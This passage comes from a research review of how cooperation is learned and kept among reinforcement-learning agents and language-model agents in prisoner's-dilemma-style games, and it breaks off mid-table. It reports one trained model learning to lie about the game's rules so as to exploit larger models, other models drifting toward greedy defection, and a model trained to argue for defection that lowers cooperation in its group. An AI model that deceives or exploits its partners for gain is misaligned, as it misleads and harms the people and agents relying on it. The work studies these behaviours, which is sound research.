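| Damped cosine | (1 − m/4,000) cos²(0.002m) | Swing up and down while shrinking toward zero |

The last schedule also adds a constant of 0.001 to each payoff.

DRIVE's cooperation stayed almost unchanged under the first three schedules. Under the cosine schedule, cooperation dipped when the multiplier was close to zero and then recovered. The multiplier is close to zero around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927, when all four payoffs are nearly equal, so there is hardly a dilemma left.

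MATE held up only in Harvest under the linear increase. The formula predicts its losses when payoffs grow, but not its losses under exponential decay, where the minimum token shrinks with the payoffs and x = 1 stays above it throughout. The problems that Phan and colleagues found with oversized tokens could plausibly explain the losses under decay, since by the end the token was about 55 times as large relative to the payoffs as at the start.

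LIO held up only in Coin with four agents, although it learns its incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, it probably failed partly because of the limit on payments, which Altmann and colleagues also set at 3. An agent needs an incentive of more than 10 from the beginning under the step schedule, and more than 3 after epoch 2,000 under the linear increase. The limit cannot explain why LIO was especially sensitive to the cosine schedule, which never raises the payoffs above their original size.

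Inequity aversion is harder to explain. Its penalties grow and shrink with the payoffs, so nothing in its matrix explains why a change of scale would matter. But Altmann and colleagues report that the changes affected it in both versions of Coin, where it never did better than learners with no incentive scheme.

The step schedule is also a weaker test of lasting cooperation than the others. It begins at ten times the normal payoffs, so the agents never learn to cooperate at the original scale. A failure may mean that cooperation never developed, rather than that it collapsed.

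Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, disrupted the environment instead of rescaling the payoffs. They recorded agents sharing an apple tree and scored how well each group withstood disruption. The score compares disrupted and undisrupted runs on how much agents eat, how many apples remain, how unequal the shares are and how long agents go without food. It combines the four results with a harmonic mean, so one bad result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, results of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

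The researchers then fitted a reward function that gives more resilient runs a higher total, and trained new agents on it. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual rewards ran out of apples less often and maintained their performance under disruption. As with DRIVE, the agents kept receiving the added reward, so the experiment tests the incentive more than any lasting disposition to cooperate.

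### When the payments stop

Altmann and colleagues designed every schedule to preserve the order T > R > P > S, except when the cosine flattens the payoffs. None of the schedules made temptation larger relative to the other payoffs, and the agents kept exchanging incentives throughout. Cooperation therefore remained the more rewarding choice for agents using DRIVE, so the experiments did not test whether it survives when defection becomes more rewarding. If the exchange stops, only the game's own payoffs remain and, as Altmann and colleagues point out, mutual defection is again a possible equilibrium.

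The exchange could also fail because an agent can profit by not taking part. In the two-player version of DRIVE, a defector that does not send its reward avoids the penalty and keeps T, while its victim is left with S. The agents in the experiments could not withhold their rewards because the exchange was a fixed part of their program. Agents free to choose would be tempted to withhold them as well as to defect. In larger groups, one honest neighbor is enough to penalize a defector, but only if the defector first sends its reward.

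Phan and colleagues tested disturbances of this kind with MATE. In Coin with four agents, one agent that ignored the exchange lowered cooperation, but it stayed above the level of learners without tokens. In Harvest with 12 agents, one such agent made no difference. Performance in Harvest also held up when as many as 40% of messages were lost at random, but it dropped sharply at 80%. MATE can evidently work when some payments go missing, but Phan and colleagues did not test ending the exchange altogether for agents that had already learned to cooperate.

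Baumann and colleagues ran such a test in 2018, with an outside planner making the payments. They also tried a planner that could only move rewards from one player to the other, like a redistributive tax. While this planner was active, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached 91.4%, compared with 98.7% for the unrestricted planner. The AI Economist, a 2020 project at Salesforce, applied learned taxation to a much richer simulation. Its agents gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner learned income tax rates that balanced equality against productivity. The aim was to find a good tax, not to see how people would behave after its repeal.

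When Baumann and colleagues switched their unrestricted planner off, cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma and persisted in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, mutual cooperation fell partway, from 99.0% to an average of 53.8% after another 4,000 rounds, compared with 3.7% for pairs that had never had a planner. The ten runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. A player in Chicken can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, but its partner then does better to keep cooperating than to defect too. The gain from defecting against a cooperator was also only 0.5, half the gain in the prisoner's dilemma, so some of the remaining cooperation may have persisted because the players were still slowly unlearning it.

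At first the planner rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, punishing the rare defection was cheaper, so the planner stopped paying for mutual cooperation, and its spending fell nearly to zero before it was removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players still needed the planner even though it was spending almost nothing, because only the prospect of a fine made defection unprofitable.

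## Learning to reciprocate so that defection does not pay

Extra rewards for cooperating sustain cooperation only while someone keeps providing them. An agent can also make cooperation worthwhile by cooperating with partners that cooperate and retaliating against those that do not. Unlike peer incentives, this transfers no reward between agents.

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting against a partner that always cooperates earns 5 in every round and cooperating earns only 3, so a learner that maximizes its own reward will come to exploit that partner. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, removes most of this gain. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, while always cooperating earns 30. A player that knows the game is about to end can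 earn 32 by defecting only in the tenth round. The payoff matrix is the same against both partners, so always defecting earns less against tit-for-tat only because tit-for-tat responds to defection.

Naive learners seldom find such a strategy on their own. Opponent shaping is an attempt to get them there.

### LOLA

The first such method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built around a prediction of the partner's next update. A naive learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its own expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and takes its partner's parameters θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

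V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next. For small steps, this adds to the ordinary gradient a term proportional to

(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

Here ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the learner gains or loses when its partner's policy changes, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how the learner's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. Retaliation gives the partner a reason to learn to cooperate, and the extra term credits the learner for this effect on the partner.

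Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and ended up playing tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for the naive pairs. Shaping also gave a LOLA learner an advantage over a naive partner, with the LOLA learner earning −1.28 and the partner −1.54.

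LOLA needs the partner's parameters. When agents in the game Coin had to estimate these from behavior, the share of the coins they took that were their own color fell from about 80% to about 60%. LOLA also assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when the partner uses LOLA too. As *COLA* (2022) explains, each agent then tries to steer the other without adapting to the other's attempts to steer it.

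### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced the imagined learning step with numbers that reinforcement learning already uses. An advantage is the amount by which a move turns out better than the agent expected in that situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

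A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t).

The bracket adds up how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the added term. That term has these effects:

| The agent's recent results | A move that helps the partner | A move that hurts the partner |
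|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
| Worse than expected | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's last two advantages were both +1, the term in brackets is 1.71 and the total is −1 + 0.45 × 1.71 × 3, or about 1.3. Training then makes cooperation more likely, even though the agent's own advantage from it is negative. If they were both −1, the total is about −3.3, and training makes cooperation less likely.

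Duque and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that the partner chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Under this assumption, an agent can change what the partner does by changing what the partner's actions are worth. They also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The term therefore does not disturb a pair that already plays a stable form of reciprocity. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term cannot by itself move agents out of it once they have fully settled there.

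With small neural networks, Advantage Alignment produced something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tried it in a harvesting game, where five copies of a trained agent shared apple bushes with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best rival method.

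Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result and failed in all six runs. No code was available for the original experiment, so they rebuilt it, and their version may differ in some way that matters. Still, the failure is a reason not to rely on the small-network result alone.

### Language models drift toward greed

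Language models bring habits from earlier training to these games, so they might be less likely to learn to defect than small networks trained from scratch. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the moves A and B to make it harder for the models to recognize the game. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. Both players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If the claims exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion to their claims.

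Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player secretly receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The ten coins on offer are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players each send one message, then claim coins simultaneously. Afterwards both see the hands and the claims, so they can detect a lie before the next round. Over many rounds, the players do best by telling the truth and leaving all the coins to whoever values them more.

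The next table gives the average payoffs per round under these rules. In the two splitting games, a defector always claims everything. A cooperator claims everything it values more than its partner does, nothing its partner values more, and half of what they value equally.

| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
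| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

All three are social dilemmas, but the temptation to defect in Trust-and-Split is slight. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2.5 points a round, and the cooperator loses 25.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with naive multi-agent learning, each model playing against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff began above the greedy payoff of 1 and drifted down toward it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before their payoffs collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models began with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. The models trained on Trust-and-Split usually told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway.

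The models were cooperative at first but lost that cooperativeness as they continued learning. It had come from their general training rather than from rewards for cooperating in these games, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation learned for reward would also be lost.

Naive learning does not always lead to defection either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which choose each move after reading the whole game so far, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents learned to defect when the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed strategies.

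Weis and colleagues argue that varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, and that this adaptability leaves it open to extortion. To check this, they froze one such agent and trained a new learner against it. The new learner got the frozen agent to cooperate while keeping the larger share. When two of these extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. So the outcome of naive learning depends on the partners as well as the payoffs, at least for small models in this game.

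### Training language models to reciprocate

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment instead. To estimate advantages, they ran several games from the same random starting conditions and compared each result with the average of the others. They also had each agent play about half of its games against older versions of itself.

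The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, eight times on each game and paired the trained models with other agents. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors were simple scripts. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers used trained models there instead. The defectors were naive learners, and the cooperators were models rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs. Where the two payoffs in a cell differ, they are listed in the same order as the names.

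| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Two models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. They earned only 17.5 against defectors. A cooperator that claimed all the coins whenever it held the winning hand would have earned 25, so these models must have given up coins even when the coins were worth more to them. They had no reason during training to stop cooperating with a greedy partner.

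The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors, and their partners earned less by being greedy. Against them, a defector earned 30.0, while another Advantage Alignment agent earned 41.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and lost only the opening round to a defector. Over ten rounds, the agent would average 0.9 per round and the defector 1.4.

Without the added term (β = 0), every run became greedy, even though the agents still played against older versions of themselves. Those versions were probably much less varied than the random strategies that Weis and colleagues used. When β was too high, some agents learned to raise the term by doing badly themselves, because it is also positive when the agent's past advantages and the partner's current advantage are both negative.

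Even with a suitable β, two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended with greedy play, which lowers the averages in the table. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 of a possible 50. Training failed entirely on Olmo3 7B Instruct with the settings chosen for Qwen. In all three runs, the model's output became malformed after roughly 400 steps.

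All of these games have two players, so an agent always knows whom to punish. The formula extends to larger groups by adding up the advantages of all the others. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors. They first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise there was hardly any dilemma. Their agents ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, but these agents were small networks, not language models.

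### A new learner against a fixed partner

Average scores against known opponents can miss weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. Piche and colleagues therefore held one player fixed and trained a new Qwen model to earn as much as it could against that player in Trust-and-Split.

When the fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running at low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, partly by misstating the rules. For example, when the learner held scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The learner learned to lie from the game's rewards, though some models lie for profit without any such training. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, the same thing happened after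 about 150 steps.

Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner found no way to profit from greed and learned to cooperate. This result, averaged over eight runs, is the clearest evidence that reciprocity changes a partner's incentives, because the same kind of learner in the same game behaved in opposite ways depending on its opponent.

Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, the Advantage Alignment agent had trained extensively on this game, so the result does not show that GPT-OSS-120B is less cooperative by nature. Prompting alone did not close the gap for Qwen. When told to play tit-for-tat, the untrained model did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the splitting games. Prompting might be enough for newer and stronger models.

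### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's rewards

During training, Advantage Alignment requires information about how well the partner is doing, which a rival company's agent is unlikely to share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses only the agent's own rewards and a model that predicts the partner's moves.

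The agent learns Q(own move, partner's move), the long-run value to itself of each pair of moves. To estimate what its partner gets, it swaps the positions and looks up its own value for the partner's role. Its cooperative policy maximizes

Q(own move, partner's move) + α × Q(partner's predicted move, own move).

Morri and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. As a rough illustration, let α = 1 and use one round's payoffs as the values. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, which makes it easy to exploit. Against PPO, a standard learning algorithm that maximizes its own reward, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 per round and PPO earned 3.7.

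The full method adds a second policy, which learns to defect because it subtracts the partner's estimated value. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of a cooperative partner's. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

With this switch, the PPO learner learned to cooperate. The two players together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 per round, while two PPO learners earned 2. The result was the same whether the researchers trained and froze the two policies beforehand or let them learn during the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim. There the pair earned 19.3 of a possible 20 with the frozen policies and 16.8 with the learning ones, compared with 14 for two PPO learners.

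Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. The pair's total reward was 14 when both were PPO learners, 16 when one player used the switching method and 18 when that player always used the cooperative policy. These differences are uncertain because results varied between runs. The switching agent retaliated by zapping its partner out of play, which also stopped the partner from cleaning. Like the language model experiments, this study covers only two players.

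### Cooperation that depends on the partner

Agents trained in these ways show little restraint toward partners that do not retaliate. In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7, although both could have earned 127.5. Lee and colleagues found a starker case with a learning rule trained to maximize an agent's long-run payoff. Two copies of an agent using this rule both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, the agent cooperated only 16.4% of the time but got the learner to cooperate 92.9% of the time. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over the matches, not only on its final policy.

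The threat of retaliation also works only within a range of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player facing tit-for-tat can defect once and then cooperate to restore peace. It gains T − R now and loses R − S a round later, so steady cooperation remains the best reply only if

T − R ≤ γ(R − S).

With γ = 0.9, the limit is T = 5.7. Raising T from 5 to 5.8 would therefore flip the partner's incentive toward defection, even though mutual cooperation would still earn the pair more than taking turns at exploitation. Grim trigger, which responds to any defection by defecting forever, would keep cooperation profitable up to T = 21, but a single mistake would end cooperation permanently.

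A frozen agent that copied its partner's last move could not detect a change in payoffs, but a language model can read the new payoffs in its instructions and might react. None of these experiments raised T after training, so they don't show how a trained reciprocator would respond. They do show that agents can learn a conditional strategy that keeps cooperation profitable for a self-interested partner. The way these agents treat partners that never retaliate suggests that they have not acquired a separate disposition to cooperate when defection is more profitable.

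## Training language models on moral rewards and testing them in other games

A model trained to reciprocate cooperates because its partner would otherwise retaliate. Developers can instead reward a model directly for moral behavior, whatever its partner does later. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* and then tested the models in games that were not part of their training. This is the closest published experiment to a test of rewarded cooperation in a language model with frozen weights.

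### Four rewards for one game

The researchers took Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and trained it for 1,000 episodes on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt asked the model to get the highest score it could. The reward used in training was one of these four:

| Reward | What the model receives for a move |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
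| Utilitarian | Its own payoff plus its partner's |
| Mixed | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round |

In deontological ethics, whether an act is right depends on whether it breaks a rule, and in utilitarian ethics it depends on the total welfare the act produces. The moral rewards are "intrinsic" in the machine learning sense because the designer adds them to the game.

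With the familiar payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the utilitarian reward for cooperating is 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector. Defecting earns 4 and 2 against the same opponents, so cooperating earns 2 more in either case.

Under the mixed reward, the best move depends on the partner's last move. If the partner cooperated last round, defecting now earns 4 − 3 = 1 if the partner cooperates again and 1 − 3 = −2 if it defects. Cooperating earns 3 or 0 in the same cases, so it is again worth 2 more. If the partner defected last round, there is no penalty and defecting is worth 1 more. A model that considers one round at a time would therefore learn something like tit-for-tat. The purely deontological reward favors neither move after the partner defects, because both then earn 0.

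In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that maximizes total welfare and a model that always cooperates make the same choices. They earn the same utilitarian reward however long the training lasts, so telling them apart requires testing them in a different game.

In the same game, a frozen model also could not have responded to the end of the moral reward, because that reward was part of the training procedure, not the prompt, which asked for points.

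### Four unfamiliar games

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. Two were the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the fourth, Defective Coordination, both players do best if both choose the action labeled "defect".

The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator in these games, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a response to one payoff matrix. But Chicken is the only one of the four in which defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. None of the tests raised T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, in the prisoner's dilemma.

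The utilitarian model kept cooperating even where defection would have raised the joint payoff. Suppose each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their choices differ. A model that maximized welfare would defect to try to reach the joint payoff of 8. The trained model behaved more like one that had simply learned to cooperate, which would reach a joint payoff of at most 2.

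A model that cooperates regardless of payoffs might well keep cooperating when T rises. But it would do so for the same reason that it cooperates where cooperation does harm, so this would be weak evidence that it had acquired the value its designers intended.

The models' behavior also changed when the researchers reused the action names from training but swapped their meanings. A model that chose entirely by consequences would have picked the other name and cooperated just as often, so the models had apparently learned, at least in part, to respond to the names themselves.

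*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the models generalize. This is a fair objection to claims about moral reasoning in general. But similar games are useful for testing the narrower question of whether cooperation persists when payoffs change, because they change the incentives and little else.

### Larger models and more distant tests

Later work has applied rewards of this kind to larger models, though without reversing the payoffs. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, then gave them written moral dilemmas. The largest model became much more resistant to abandoning ethical choices when assigned a ruthless persona, although playing a named fictional villain still had some effect.

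*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to interactive environments unrelated to the training games. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions there, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and only when the game's complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a two-player reciprocity game, so the cooperation that Tennant and colleagues produced might not extend far beyond similar games.

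### Learning from worked examples

A developer can also teach a model to cooperate without rewarding it during play, by using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this method to make a "rational" and a "moral" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first posted in July 2025.

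Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Every example had different payoffs and included the calculation leading to the answer. The rational examples maximized the player's own expected payoff. The moral examples maximized

(1 − κ) × (expected own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

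with κ = 0.5. The second term is a simple version of Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both sets of examples assumed that other players cooperate about as rarely as people had in an earlier experiment.

The researchers then tested both versions and the original model on six sets of payoffs in each of three games. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which grows, and the other can return a share or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other can reject an unequal one, which leaves both with very little. Each game was separate, so no reply could affect a later round.

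| Choice | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invest | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return a share | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
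| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The most revealing choice is the reply to a cooperative first move. The partner has already moved and can't retaliate, so a player who cooperates gives up T − R. The rational version never cooperated here, and the moral version usually did.

The moral version also responded to payoffs, unlike the utilitarian model that Tennant and colleagues trained. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, it answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time. Two players who both cooperate get 45 each. If both instead cooperate when moving first and defect when replying, the first mover gets 10 and the second gets 90, an average of 50. Universal cooperation is therefore not the best common rule, so the moral formula would suggest this drop.

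With T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10, however, the moral version always reciprocated. If everyone follows the same rule, cooperation is now better, at 55 against 50, but the formula gives half its weight to the player's own interest. Under the assumptions about other players used in training, cooperating first and defecting in reply scores 41.4, while cooperating in both positions scores 41.0. So the model had learned a rule that depends on payoffs, but it was somewhat more cooperative than the formula used to produce its examples.

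Training on hundreds of payoff combinations may explain why this model was more sensitive than one trained on a single game. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because GPT-4o is also far more capable and the training methods differed.

The training carried over less to the other games. A selfish player in the trust game would always keep the money, but the rational version returned a share 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every 85–15 split, although accepting would have earned it 15 points and rejecting earned 10. The moral version accepted that split 2% of the time, although Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player would accept any offer. Both versions' choices seem to reflect some idea of fairness that was not in their formulas.

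### Better behavior or higher expectations?

Lu and colleagues also asked the models to predict what other players would do. The moral version predicted that 85% would cooperate when moving first and 80% would return cooperation. Its training examples were based on assumed rates of 33% and 28%.

Given these predictions, some of the model's cooperation is in its own interest. In the game with T = 80, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 20, the model predicted that 90% of players would return cooperation and 11% would answer defection with cooperation. Opening with cooperation then has an expected payoff of 60.5, compared with about 31 for defecting, so a purely selfish player with the same expectations would also cooperate. Only the choice to cooperate after the other player has cooperated shows the model accepting a lower payoff.

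Training can change a model's expectations of others without using any games. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on documents that attributed different motives to people who use AI. In trust games, copies trained on documents about exploitative users expected less reciprocity and sent less money than those trained on documents about helpful ones. A model that cooperates more after training may therefore do so partly because it expects better of its partner, and that part of the increase could disappear if the partner defects.

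Lu and colleagues also tested the moral version of GPT-4o in a market where two sellers repeatedly set prices. In this market, cooperation between the sellers means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the original model charged nearly the monopoly price, the rational version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive level. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral version charged well below the competitive level.

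A model that had learned to cooperate with any opponent, or that applied the training formula to the two sellers, would have kept prices up, since both sellers earn more if both charge more. The moral version may have been taking customers into account, but the prices alone can't show why it charged so little.

### Cooperation under selfish instructions

Changing the instructions is another way to put pressure on a cooperative model. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on cooperative arguments from a larger model. They kept only examples in which the larger model cooperated regardless of what the opponent had done and justified this by the common good. They also removed any in which it reasoned about retaliation, so the training was nearly the reverse of teaching reciprocity.

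The training game was a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discuss each move and vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, and points are multiplied by 3 in the fifth round, 5 in the eighth and 10 in the tenth. Betraying a cooperative opponent therefore gains a team 3 extra points in an ordinary round but 30 in the last, when the other team can no longer retaliate.

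In versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, teams of five trained models cooperated in 95.6% of rounds, compared with 24.8% for untrained teams. Even if every defection fell in the three high-stakes rounds, the trained teams would still have cooperated in about 85% of those. Teams of five control models, trained by the same method on general reasoning examples, cooperated only 31% of the time, so most of the increase came from the content of the cooperative examples.

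The researchers then tested the trained model, without further training, in a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. After agreeing on a trade, an agent can honor it or cheat. The researchers prompted every agent to exploit others. In a population of trained models, 91.5% of interactions led to a completed trade and 85% of the agents avoided starvation. For untrained models, the figures were 21.6% and 13%.

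The training clearly outweighed the instruction, but whether it outweighed the incentives is less certain. Agents remember who cheated them and may starve if nobody trades with them, so honest trading can serve an agent's own interest. The trained agents also met only other trained agents. They had learned from examples that excluded retaliation, so they might do badly among exploiters, like the unconditional cooperators that Piche and colleagues tested.

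The method also worked for defection. When Hsing and colleagues ran it again with arguments for defection and put one of the resulting models in a group of untrained Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Selfish training first, moral training second

All of these tests measured the result after training had ended. Tennant and colleagues also ran an experiment with continued learning, in which they trained the model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The model stopped using its selfish strategy, which shows that moral rewards can undo selfish training.

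It does not show whether moral training would survive later selfish rewards, because the selfish training came first. No published study appears to have tried the opposite order with a language model. Piche and colleagues found that selfish training eroded cooperation, but the cooperation had come from the models' general training. Singh trained a separate model on each reward, so no model switched from one reward to another.

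The two directions may not be equally easy, and cooperation can look more durable than selfishness just because the rewards are on different scales. In the matrix used earlier, the utilitarian reward makes cooperating worth 2 more than defecting, while the selfish reward makes defecting worth only 1 more in a single round. For the simple learner with one number as its policy, the time needed to change is inversely proportional to this difference. Going from 1% cooperation to 50% under the utilitarian reward would take about 54 units of time, and going from 99% to 50% under the selfish reward would take about 108.

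If the original model leans toward cooperation, a penalty for moving away from that model helps moral training and hinders selfish training. An experiment in the reverse order, with moral training first, would therefore need a baseline copy trained only on the selfish reward. If both copies ended up defecting equally often, the moral training would at most have delayed defection.

Such an experiment would also need a partner that a selfish player does better by exploiting than by cooperating with. Singh used tit-for-tat, but a sufficiently patient selfish learner should cooperate with that partner anyway. A model that kept cooperating with it after a switch to selfish rewards might simply have found the most profitable strategy.

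## Language model agents in games where defection pays more

Many language models cooperate in games that nobody trained them to play, perhaps because general training on human preferences favors considerate answers. An experimenter can test how strong this tendency is by describing a game in the prompt, with payoffs that favor defection, without changing the model's weights. Unlike most agents with frozen weights, the model can read the payoffs and respond to them. These experiments measure a tendency the model already had, not whether cooperation learned for reward survives, because the model was never rewarded for cooperating in such games, as it would be in moral-reward training.

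### Moral reasons against higher payoffs

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play two repeated two-player games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in a simulation called MoralSim.

The researchers presented each game either neutrally or with one of three stories. In the first, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival AI companies can gain users by training on private data. In the third, competing manufacturers choose between a safe household cleaner and a cheaper, polluting one. The payoffs still favor defection. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, a company that violates privacy alone captures 75% of the new users. In a month with 100 new users, it gains 75 (T) and its rival gains 25 (S). If both respect privacy, each gains 50 (R). If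 both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, and each gains 30 (P).

Each model's partner was a simple program that either always cooperated or always defected. Half of the set-ups also included a survival threat, meaning the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal. The table shows how often each model cooperated or, in the public goods game, what share of its money it contributed. The figures are averaged over both games, both types of partner and both survival conditions.

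| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% |
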